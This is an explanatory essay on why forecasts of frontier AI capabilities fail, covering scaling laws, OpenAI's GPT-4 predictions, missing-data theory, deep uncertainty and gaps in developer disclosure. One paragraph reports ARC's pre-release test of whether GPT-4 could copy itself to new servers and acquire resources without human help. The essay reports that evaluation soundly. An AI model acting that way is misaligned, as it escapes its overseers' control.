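# Missing Data and Deep Uncertainty in Forecasts of Frontier AI Capabilities

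## What is being forecast, when, and from what information

A capability forecast is an estimate of what an AI model will be able to do, made before its developer trains it or before its release. A capability is what a model can do on a specified kind of task under specified conditions, such as fixing a bug in a program with a code editor and an hour of computing time. The forecasts that attract the most attention are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts for governments and the public.

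Because of that cost, engineers would like to forecast whether a larger training run will be worth the money before they start it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that economists and governments also have an interest in forecasts, because regulation, taxation and safety planning all depend on some view of what the next models will do.

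### The chain from training inputs to ability

Most forecasts go through a chain of intermediate quantities:

training inputs → loss → downstream scores → ability in use

The inputs are model size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model); the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words); and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. A common approximation is that compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Training compute alone is an imperfect measure of effort because methods improve, so the same number of operations achieves more each year. Forecasters correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied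 by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year, which is a wide range for a forecast several years ahead.

In the first and most general stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average penalty for having given the actual next token too little probability, so lower is better. (Technically the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability: about 0.7 if the model gave the right token one chance in two, about 2.3 if it gave one in ten.)

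Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted equation that describes the fall. The most widely used form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also adopt, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model and however much it reads. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Researchers train a set of small models, fit the five constants, and read off the loss of a model they have not built.

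The second link runs from loss to downstream scores, which are results on particular tasks. Many of these tasks are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a question on a multiple-choice benchmark counts as right if the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any other option. The score therefore depends on how the correct answer's probability compares with those of a few specific alternatives, and average skill at predicting text affects that comparison only indirectly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* described in 2022 how researchers could predict a model's loss but not its specific capabilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, find that performance on individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale even when loss follows a smooth curve.

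Researchers disagree about how far this second link can be forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) is on one side of the dispute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training budget without using the loss, is on the other. Lourie and colleagues work from an earlier finding that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even where nobody could have named those capabilities in advance. This helps explain the disagreement, because the loss can determine what a model is able to do without allowing a forecaster to identify what that is.

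The last link, from a pre-trained model to useful work, is the longest. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Then comes elicitation, the use of prompting, tools, software and computing time to draw out what the model can do. A developer may let the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, or wrap it in software ("scaffolding") that lets it browse the web, run code and keep notes. These choices can change the result without changing the underlying model. Even with good elicitation, a high score may not translate into useful work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and mention an AI agent whose code ran correctly but needed a good deal of human repair to its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

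### Before training and before release

Before training, there is no model to test, so a forecast has to rely on results from smaller or earlier models and an assumption about how those results carry over. The developer is much better placed than outsiders to make this forecast. It knows how much compute it plans to use, what data it has collected and its training method, and it can train small models by the same method specifically to extrapolate from them. It also has records of its previous models, including any it never released.

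A government or an independent forecaster has the published scores of past models, estimates of computing power inferred from chips and data centres, and whatever the developer chooses to disclose. Outsiders can train small models, but because their training methods and data differ from the developer's, these models are weaker evidence about the developer's large model than its own small models are.

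Before release, the model already exists, so the developer can measure its loss and scores instead of forecasting them. The last link of the chain is still uncertain, because users may get more out of the model with tools, prompts and amounts of computing time that the testers haven't tried. The developer can study this directly while it continues to train the model. Outside testers can use only the versions the developer allows, for as long as it allows. Governments mostly learn about the model from the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often keep information to themselves, such as training data, safety problems that arose during development and results of internal evaluations. They add that leading companies use models internally that are more capable than any they offer the public.

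Before a model is released, its developer can mostly measure its capabilities, while an outsider without access still has to forecast them from nearly the same evidence as before training began.

### The GPT-4 predictions

The best-known public case is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives the results of two forecasts that the company had made from smaller models.

The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is training compute and c is the loss that more compute cannot remove. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from it. The prediction was very close to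 the loss that GPT-4 reached.

The second went one link further, to a downstream score. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most one thousandth of its compute, using a relation of the form

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Because the extrapolation uses the logarithm of the pass rate, the difference between solving a problem once in a thousand tries and once in a hundred is informative, even though a small model with the lower rate would look like a failure on an ordinary test. A model that never solves a problem has no usable pass rate, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how the smaller models did. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using information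 available before training started. The report plots the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate. Surprisingly, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and the report does not explain why.

OpenAI also named a kind of task that it considered hard to predict. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen with size across earlier OpenAI models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier results would have predicted a poor score, and adding more small models from the falling part of the curve would only have made the forecaster more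 confident in that prediction.

These were real forecasts, and two of them were accurate. But they covered only loss on code and pass rates on short programming problems for which small models already had some success, and OpenAI claimed only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made these forecasts, because the company withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The published graphs measure compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see how many times more compute GPT-4 used than the smaller models, but not how much any of them used.

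In *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, an independent forecaster reviews predictions made outside OpenAI, without any of that information. The method followed the same steps as above. It estimated the inputs, converted them to a loss using a published scaling law, and converted the loss to a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using a straight line fitted to earlier models. It also relied on the assumption that OpenAI had made no significant algorithmic advance, meaning that effective compute had not grown faster than actual compute.

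The forecaster had predicted a loss of 1.87 per word. After GPT-4's release there was still no comparable published loss to check this against, so the forecaster used the straight line relating loss to MMLU score in reverse, and inferred a loss of about 1.85 from GPT-4's score of 86.4%. From that loss and an estimate of the training compute, the forecaster then inferred a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters. The match between 1.87 and 1.85 is a weak test of the prediction because the second number depends on the forecaster's own conversion between loss and score. If that conversion was wrong, the implied loss was wrong too, and nothing in the public record would show it.

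GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before the report appeared. During that time OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this. But it could not fine-tune them for the task, and it did not have the version OpenAI later released, which was better at solving problems and could take in more text at once. Any conclusion about the released model was therefore still a forecast, and OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both the final model and its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgement.

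### Longer post-training, shorter extrapolations

Post-training seems to have mattered little for GPT-4's performance, at least on exams. OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, and the average scores were about the same. A forecast of those scores based on pre-training alone could therefore have been fairly accurate.

That is much less true of the systems that followed. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements now come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two successive OpenAI reasoning models. Post-training can change scores a lot while pre-training compute stays constant, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the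 Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes large differences among models of similar compute as a result. OpenAI's 2023 equations use only pre-training compute, with no term for post-training or tools, so they would give all of those models nearly the same forecast.

Researchers have also begun to fit curves to reinforcement learning, but they have extrapolated over much smaller ranges. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run and successfully predicted the next 50,000. They extrapolated by a factor of two, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated by factors of 1,000 and 10,000. Their test questions also came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the training questions. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) successfully extrapolates from models of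 up to 32 billion parameters to one of 72 billion, also in mathematics. Neither result provides much evidence about an agent that works for hours with a browser and a code editor.

A more recent test shows that extrapolation can fail even over a factor of two. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two equations to the first 200 steps of their training runs. In the first, the score rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. In the second, it levels off towards a ceiling. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over those 200 steps. The researchers then continued training to step 350. The scores of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the first equation. When some coding problems were added to the same base model's training, its scores began to level off, and the first equation predicted too much. The researchers had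 run the experiment themselves and had its inputs on record, but they could not tell from the early results which equation would hold later.

Researchers had concluded that scaling laws for loss were unreliable in very small models. Lourie and colleagues found that the law did hold in these models, but poor choices of training settings had hidden it. No law was visible when they tried 4 different settings at each model size, but with 256 it was clear and accurate. The forecasters had lacked data good enough to show that the equation fit.

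The two cases look alike from outside because in both, someone extrapolated from small runs and the extrapolation could not be trusted. Better records would have helped in the second case but done little in the first. So we should ask of any failed forecast of a frontier model whether a fact was missing or whether nobody knew how the facts combine.

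## Missing data and deep uncertainty defined

A single equation has room for both kinds of failure:

y = f(x, z; θ) + e

The outcome y is what the forecaster wants to know, such as a model's benchmark score. The inputs x are those the forecaster knows to matter, such as training compute. The factors z also affect y, but the forecaster has left them out, usually without realising it. θ (theta) stands for the constants, such as the exponents in a scaling law, and f for the form of the relation, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. The term e is the variation that remains when all the recorded inputs are the same. For example, two training runs with identical settings can end with slightly different scores because they started from different random numbers.

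A forecaster can be ignorant of any of these:

- A missing value is an x, or a past y, that nobody recorded or disclosed. Outsiders who tried to forecast GPT-4 knew that its training compute mattered, but OpenAI did not publish the figure.
- A missing variable is a z. Post-training was one in OpenAI's equations for GPT-4.
- Parameter uncertainty is ignorance of θ. A forecaster may accept the usual scaling law for loss and have only a rough idea of its exponents.
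- Structural uncertainty is ignorance of f. Cheng and colleagues could not tell from their early results whether scores would keep rising or level off.
- Chance variation is e. A forecaster who knew everything else would still be wrong by this amount.

The boundaries between these categories shift as people learn more. Once someone notices that a z matters, it becomes an x, and if developers don't disclose its value, the missing variable becomes a missing value. Something similar can happen with e. If nobody records which version of the testing software each laboratory used, the resulting differences in scores look like chance until someone does.

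### Why values go missing

Statisticians who work on missing values mostly ask why the values are missing. The modern treatment starts with *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which textbooks usually credit with three categories of missing data. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introductory account, explains the categories with a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading, but benchmark scores would illustrate them just as well.

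Scores are missing completely at random if every score had the same chance of going missing, for example because a disk failed. The forecaster has fewer scores, but the remaining ones are representative. Scores are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on information the forecaster has. Suppose one developer publishes nine scores in ten and another publishes three in ten, and neither developer's choices depend on how well the models did. An average over all published scores would give the first developer too much weight, but a forecaster who knows who built each model can average each developer's scores separately and then weight those averages properly. Scores are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on something the forecaster has no record of, such as the missing score itself. This happens when a developer withholds bad results.

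In symbols, with M for the pattern of gaps, "missing at random" means

P(M | observed values, missing values) = P(M | observed values)

Rubin required this only for the pattern of gaps that occurred. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) compared definitions in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* and found that most later writers require it for every pattern that could have occurred, a stronger condition, and that several of them cite Rubin for it. They also point out that Rubin's 1976 paper does not use the term "missing completely at random". Rubin had a separate condition, that the observed data are "observed at random", and the familiar three categories came later.

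The categories determine whether a forecaster can ignore the process that caused the gaps. Rubin showed that a forecaster making Bayesian estimates can ignore this process if the values are missing at random and the parameters governing the gaps are distinct from those the forecaster wants to estimate.

Ignoring why scores are missing can bias a forecast when the gaps depend on the scores themselves. Suppose models of a certain size score 40, 50 or 60, equally often, and developers withhold every 40. The published scores will average 55, although the true average is 50, and collecting thirty thousand of them instead of thirty will only make the forecaster more certain of 55. The forecaster could not detect the problem from the published scores, because they would look the same if no model had ever scored 40. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends learning more about the causes of the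 gaps, or trying several assumptions about them to see how much the answer changes.

### Risk, mysteries and deep uncertainty

Rubin's categories apply to missing values in a table whose columns everyone agrees on. Other writers have tried to distinguish manageable ignorance from a worse kind, and they define the boundary differently.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether people can know the probabilities. Under "risk", they know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases, either from calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fire insurance. Under "uncertainty", nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. One of Knight's examples is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer forms an estimate, and even some idea of how far to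 trust it, but has too few comparable cases to check either one. A developer deciding whether to train a model much larger than any before it is in a similar position. Knight treated the distinction as a matter of degree, since nothing is absolutely unique and people can always form a group by being lax about what counts as similar.

Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, uses the plainer terms "puzzle" and "mystery" in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. A puzzle, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had, has an answer, even if we don't know it. A mystery has no definite answer yet, because it depends on the future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. Solving a puzzle takes more information, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites to get it. With mysteries, there is often too much information already, and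 the useful clues are hard to pick out.

Questions can move from one category to the other. Treverton writes that the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a mystery until the hijackers boarded their planes and a puzzle afterwards. Questions about AI capabilities can change in much the same way. GPT-4's exam scores were a mystery before OpenAI trained the model. They were a puzzle for outsiders when OpenAI had tested it but not yet published the results.

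The term "deep uncertainty" comes from research on long-term policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things:

1. the appropriate models of how the main driving forces relate to each other;
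2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty is partly a fact about a group of people, because it is defined by what they "cannot agree" on. Each expert in a dispute may be quite sure of the answer while the group is still deeply uncertain. The equation does not include values, so two officials could accept the same forecast of y and disagree about whether that level of capability would be good or bad.

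Later definitions vary. The definition in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) leaves out values, while a 2019 version by Marchau and colleagues, reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty*, adds a system's outside context and boundaries. So two people who both call a forecast deeply uncertain may mean different things.

### What unlimited data would settle

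The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career studying what a researcher could learn from unlimited data. The idea goes back to Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), which split inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generates them, and the second goes from that distribution to the constants in the equations that describe behaviour.

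Difficulties in the first step are statistical. They may be severe in a small sample, but they shrink as observations accumulate. Difficulties in the second step are identification problems, which remain even when the distribution is known exactly. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) explains that more data of the same kind do not help with these problems. Only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can. The withheld scores of 40 are an identification problem because perfect knowledge of what developers publish does not determine the average of all scores. Identification also comes in degrees, so a forecaster may be able to bound a quantity without finding its exact value.

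The five kinds of ignorance fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| What the forecaster does not know | Knight | Treverton | Lempert and colleagues | Manski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value of x | Risk if past cases supply a distribution, otherwise uncertainty | Puzzle | Deep if experts dispute the probabilities | Identification problem if the reason for the gap is unknown |
| A variable z | Usually uncertainty | Puzzle or mystery | Deep | Identification problem if z has always moved with x |
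| The constants θ | Risk, given good records | Puzzle | Deep if experts dispute the probabilities | Usually statistical |
| The form f | Uncertainty | Puzzle if f is fixed, mystery if it may change | Deep | Identification problem outside the range of the data |
| Chance variation e | Risk, given good records | Neither | Deep if experts dispute the probabilities | Statistical |

The definitions differ most over missing values. An undisclosed figure for training compute is a puzzle, since somebody at the developer knows it. But Knight described a gambler who may look into an urn of red and black balls but not count them, and he classed the gambler's guess as an estimate, the kind of probability he associated with uncertainty. On the RAND definition, too, an undisclosed figure can make a forecast deeply uncertain if experts cannot agree on probabilities for it. The developer could end that uncertainty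 by disclosing the figure, but no disclosure would reveal the right form of f if nobody knows it. Missing data can therefore be a cause of deep uncertainty, as the RAND group define it, rather than its opposite.

Treverton's distinction depends on whether the answer exists yet, while Manski's depends on whether the available data could reveal it. If f, the relation between compute and score, is a fixed fact about how training works, it is a puzzle. It can still be an identification problem, because there may be no data from small models that would reveal it. Manski's distinction is more useful for somebody deciding what evidence to collect, because it indicates what kind of evidence would help.

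Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Manski instead tends to ask first what an analyst can conclude from the data without any assumption about that process, and then adds assumptions one at a time. The first chapter of his *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) is about missing outcomes.

### When a variable is missing

Suppose a benchmark score follows this equation exactly:

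score = constant + 10 × log₁₀(compute) + 30 × log₁₀(efficiency)

A tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and a tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency adds 30. In the past, every tenfold increase in compute came with a doubling of efficiency. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, each doubling added about 9 points.

A forecaster who has data only on compute finds that each tenfold increase has added 19 points. The fit is perfect, so the forecaster expects 19 more from the next tenfold increase. If efficiency doesn't improve this time, the gain will be only 10, and the perfect fit gave no sign of this.

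Recording efficiency would not separate its effect from that of compute, because efficiency has always doubled when compute grew tenfold. The true coefficients, 10 for compute and 30 for efficiency, fit the records perfectly, but so do 19 and 0, or 4 and about 50. If compute grows tenfold while efficiency stays the same, these three pairs predict gains of 10, 19 and 4 points. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) describes the general problem: when one input has always been a function of another, the data alone cannot isolate the effect of either. Knowing that the equation is linear helps only if the relationship between the inputs is nonlinear, but here it is linear in logarithms.

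So the forecaster first has to notice that efficiency matters, and then find or create a case in which it changed separately from compute. A developer could create one by running an old training method with ten times the compute. A gain of 10 points would rule out the other two pairs.

### When two curves fit

Now suppose that compute is the only input, the forecaster knows it exactly, and three successive models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 2%, 4% and 8%. At least two curves fit these scores. On one, the score doubles at each step. The other is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, on which the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) grow by a constant factor of about 2.06 per step. The two curves are almost the same at low scores, where the odds and the score are nearly equal, but they separate as the score rises.

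| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling curve | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% |
| S-curve | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15% | 27% | 43% |

The curves differ by at most 0.03 of a percentage point over the first three steps. Telling them apart at step 2 would take a test of about two million questions. Even that test would not rule out a curve that doubles exactly up to 8% and bends afterwards. The doubling curve must fail by step 7, where it implies a score of 128%, but the first three scores are not enough to determine when.

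Manski shows that assuming smoothness does not justify extrapolation, even though few people expect a score to jump for no reason. Continuity guarantees that inputs near enough to step 3 give scores near 8%, but it does not specify how near they must be, or whether step 6 is near enough. To extrapolate, a forecaster must assume something about the whole curve, such as that the score doubles throughout. A test can detect a failure of that assumption only within the range of the data.

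### Would more data help?

People sometimes conclude from examples like this that more data cannot cure deep uncertainty. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The forecast concerns inputs beyond the range of every observation so far.
2. Within that range, several relations fit the observations equally well.
3. Beyond it, those relations lead to different forecasts.
4. More data of the same kind come from within the range, so they will fit the rival relations equally well too.
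5. The forecasters share no other ground for choosing among the relations or for giving them probabilities.
6. So more data of the same kind will leave them not knowing, or not agreeing on, the right relation.

Premise 1 holds whenever a developer plans a training run larger than any before. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because several relations may seem to fit only when the data are poor. Lourie and colleagues, for example, found a scaling law in very small models just by trying more training settings. Premise 3 is a matter of degree, since a forecaster who cares only about step 4 can use either curve and be wrong by about a point. As for premise 5, many forecasters would accept a long record of successful extrapolation as a reason to trust a curve. Forecasts of loss, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, come closer to having such a record than forecasts of how well an agent will do on long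 tasks.

Data from a new range can reveal the relation. Manski names such data as one of only two ways to judge between the rival curves, the other being a subjective view of which is more plausible. A model at step 5 would score about 32% or about 27%, depending on which curve is right, and an ordinary test of a thousand questions could tell these scores apart. The claim that more data cannot cure deep uncertainty is therefore true only of more data of the same kind.

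How reassuring this is depends on when the data arrive. A model at step 5 needs a hundred times the compute of one at step 3. If step 5 is the frontier model, the new data are the result the forecaster wanted to predict, and the same problem returns for step 6. The relation may also change, as it did when Cheng and colleagues changed the mix of training problems. Data from a longer run on the old mix could have misled a forecaster about the new one.

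The other objection comes from Bayesians, who express every uncertainty as a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. They would reject premise 5. Nobody has to choose between the two curves, because a forecaster can give each a probability and average their forecasts. Bayes' theorem supplies the rule for revision:

P(curve | scores) ∝ P(scores | curve) × P(curve)

The last term is the curve's probability before any scores are known, and the term before it is the probability the curve gave to the scores that occurred. If each curve starts at 50%, the first three scores leave both at about 50%, because both curves made those scores almost equally likely. The forecast for step 6 is therefore halfway between 64% and 43%, or about 54%. On a test of a thousand questions, a score exactly on the S-curve at step 4 would raise that curve's probability only from 50% to about 56%. A score on the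 S-curve at step 5 would raise it above 99%.

This is a serious objection, and Knight himself conceded much of it. He wrote that people do attach probabilities to unique events, and that when a decision concerns a single case, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. Treverton likewise describes doctors who treat a patient's health as a mystery and still revise their probabilities after each test. So deep uncertainty does not prevent a forecaster from stating probabilities, but there are two reasons to be cautious about relying on them.

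The true curve may not be on the list. Suppose the scores really follow an S-curve that levels off at 25%, perhaps because three-quarters of the questions need a tool that the models lack. That curve also passes within 0.15 of a percentage point of 2%, 4% and 8%, and it continues with about 13%, 18% and 21% at steps 4, 5 and 6. A Bayesian who has listed only the other two curves will see a score of 18% at step 5, where the S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 27% and the other curve gives 32%. Because 27% is closer, that S-curve receives practically all the probability, and the Bayesian confidently forecasts 43% for step 6, although the actual score is 21%.

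An alert forecaster would notice at step 5 that both curves had missed badly and would look for a third. That is good practice, but it happens only after the forecast has failed. It is also honest to set aside some probability for "something else" in advance, but "something else" has no score to include in the average. Lempert and colleagues warned of this difficulty when they wrote that the long-term future may depend on factors that are "hard to imagine based on today's experiences".

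Forecasters may also disagree about the starting probabilities. If one gives the doubling curve 80% and another gives it 20%, their forecasts for step 6 are about 60% and 47%. Further scores from steps 1 to 3 would not narrow this gap, because they do not favour one curve over the other. Bayesians often answer that such differences fade as evidence accumulates, but that requires evidence that does favour one curve. The two forecasters could instead state a range of probabilities, an approach that Manski mentions, and report that they expect between 47% and 60%. That is reasonable, but it gives up the single forecast that the Bayesian method was meant to provide.

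An individual developer betting its own money can use its own probabilities, but a government that has to satisfy both forecasters cannot. This is one reason Lempert and colleagues favour robust decision making, a search for plans that work acceptably under many different assumptions. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* similarly finds limited use for methods that require an agreed model and prior probabilities before analysis begins. The two forecasters can still use Bayes' theorem to work out which new result would end their dispute. If one of their two curves is right, a model at step 5 would probably settle it, while a model at step 4 probably would not.

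## Facts about a coming model that outsiders lack

To forecast a frontier model's capabilities, an outsider needs some idea of the developer's training compute and data, the efficiency of its methods, the amount of post-training it will do, and the current performance of its unreleased models. Developers publish very little of this for their newest models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey of AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

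### What developers choose to publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had also raised the standard for several questions (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some developers did stop disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Six developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, earned no points for basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

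These gaps are systematic. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes such differences mainly to what each company chooses to share. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mostly to businesses, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group that averages 36. A forecaster who uses only well-documented models will therefore learn mostly about models behind the frontier.

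Published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks they probably understate the real growth, because frontier developers have stopped reporting them. A forecaster who fitted a line to the published counts would conclude that models had stopped growing. Weighting the counts by developer would not correct for the missing data, because a developer that publishes nothing has no counts to weight.

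### Data, post-training and internal results

Outsiders can roughly guess the amount of training data, since leading models whose developers reported it used tens of trillions of tokens. They know much less about what the data contain. Wan and colleagues find that only IBM, of 13 developers, gives outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, and that none adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the questions used to test the model. If a model saw some of the test questions in training, its score overstates its ability, and a forecaster who fits a curve to such scores will carry that error into the forecast.

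Post-training used to add little to a model's total training compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI. It cites an estimate that developers could then multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months. An outsider who ignored post-training would then miss half of the total, up from about 1%.

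Internal results are the least visible to outsiders. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was originally an attempt to build GPT-5. One of its analysts, Josh You, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. If he is right, OpenAI knew that a very large training run had produced disappointing results, while outsiders saw only a new release called GPT-4.5. Developers also know better than outsiders how much AI is speeding up their own research. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They expect developers to measure it far better than outsiders can infer it from indirect signs.

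### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Compute is the input that outsiders estimate best. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the procedure, which depends on what the developer has disclosed:

1. If the developer has published its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure.
2. If it has published the model's size and the amount of data, Epoch AI uses the usual approximation, six times parameters times tokens, and multiplies it by the number of times the model went through the data. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these Epoch AI counts only that fraction.
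3. If those figures are missing but there is information about the hardware, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice.
4. If the hardware is also unknown, Epoch AI works backwards from the model's benchmark scores.

The hardware method is easy to follow in the case of ImageGPT, a 2020 model. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip called the V100, which can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. Large training runs usually reach 30% to 50% of maximum speed, and Epoch AI assumed 30%:

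2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22, about 1.7 times as much, which is a small error by the standards of this subject.

Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. It checks the method by leaving out some of the known results, and combines the estimate with any other evidence about the developer's resources. The method depends on the model being about as efficient as those with known compute, so Epoch AI sometimes restricts the fit to models of similar efficiency.

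Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% intervals:

| Label | Error either way | Years of growth at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 0.7 |
| Likely | 10x | 1.4 |
| Speculative | 31x | 2.1 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's figure for how fast the largest training runs have grown. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The upper end of a speculative interval is almost a thousand times the lower end.

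Estimates of a single model's training compute can rest on very little evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 starts from an earlier, smaller model whose compute Anthropic had not published either. One guess for 2026 models, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The writer thinks this figure is probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well.

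### A newer model with less compute

Many forecasts make up for missing facts by assuming that each release uses more compute than the last. This assumption held for OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.5. Each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

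Epoch AI attributes this to post-training having become a more efficient use of compute. It roughly estimates that new methods for training models to reason let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and was under competitive pressure to release something, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The resulting model beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

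All of this concerns only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, since its yearly research compute spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A forecaster who sees spending rise therefore cannot conclude that the next model's training run will be larger. The same caution applies to the more recent figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which show compute spending growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

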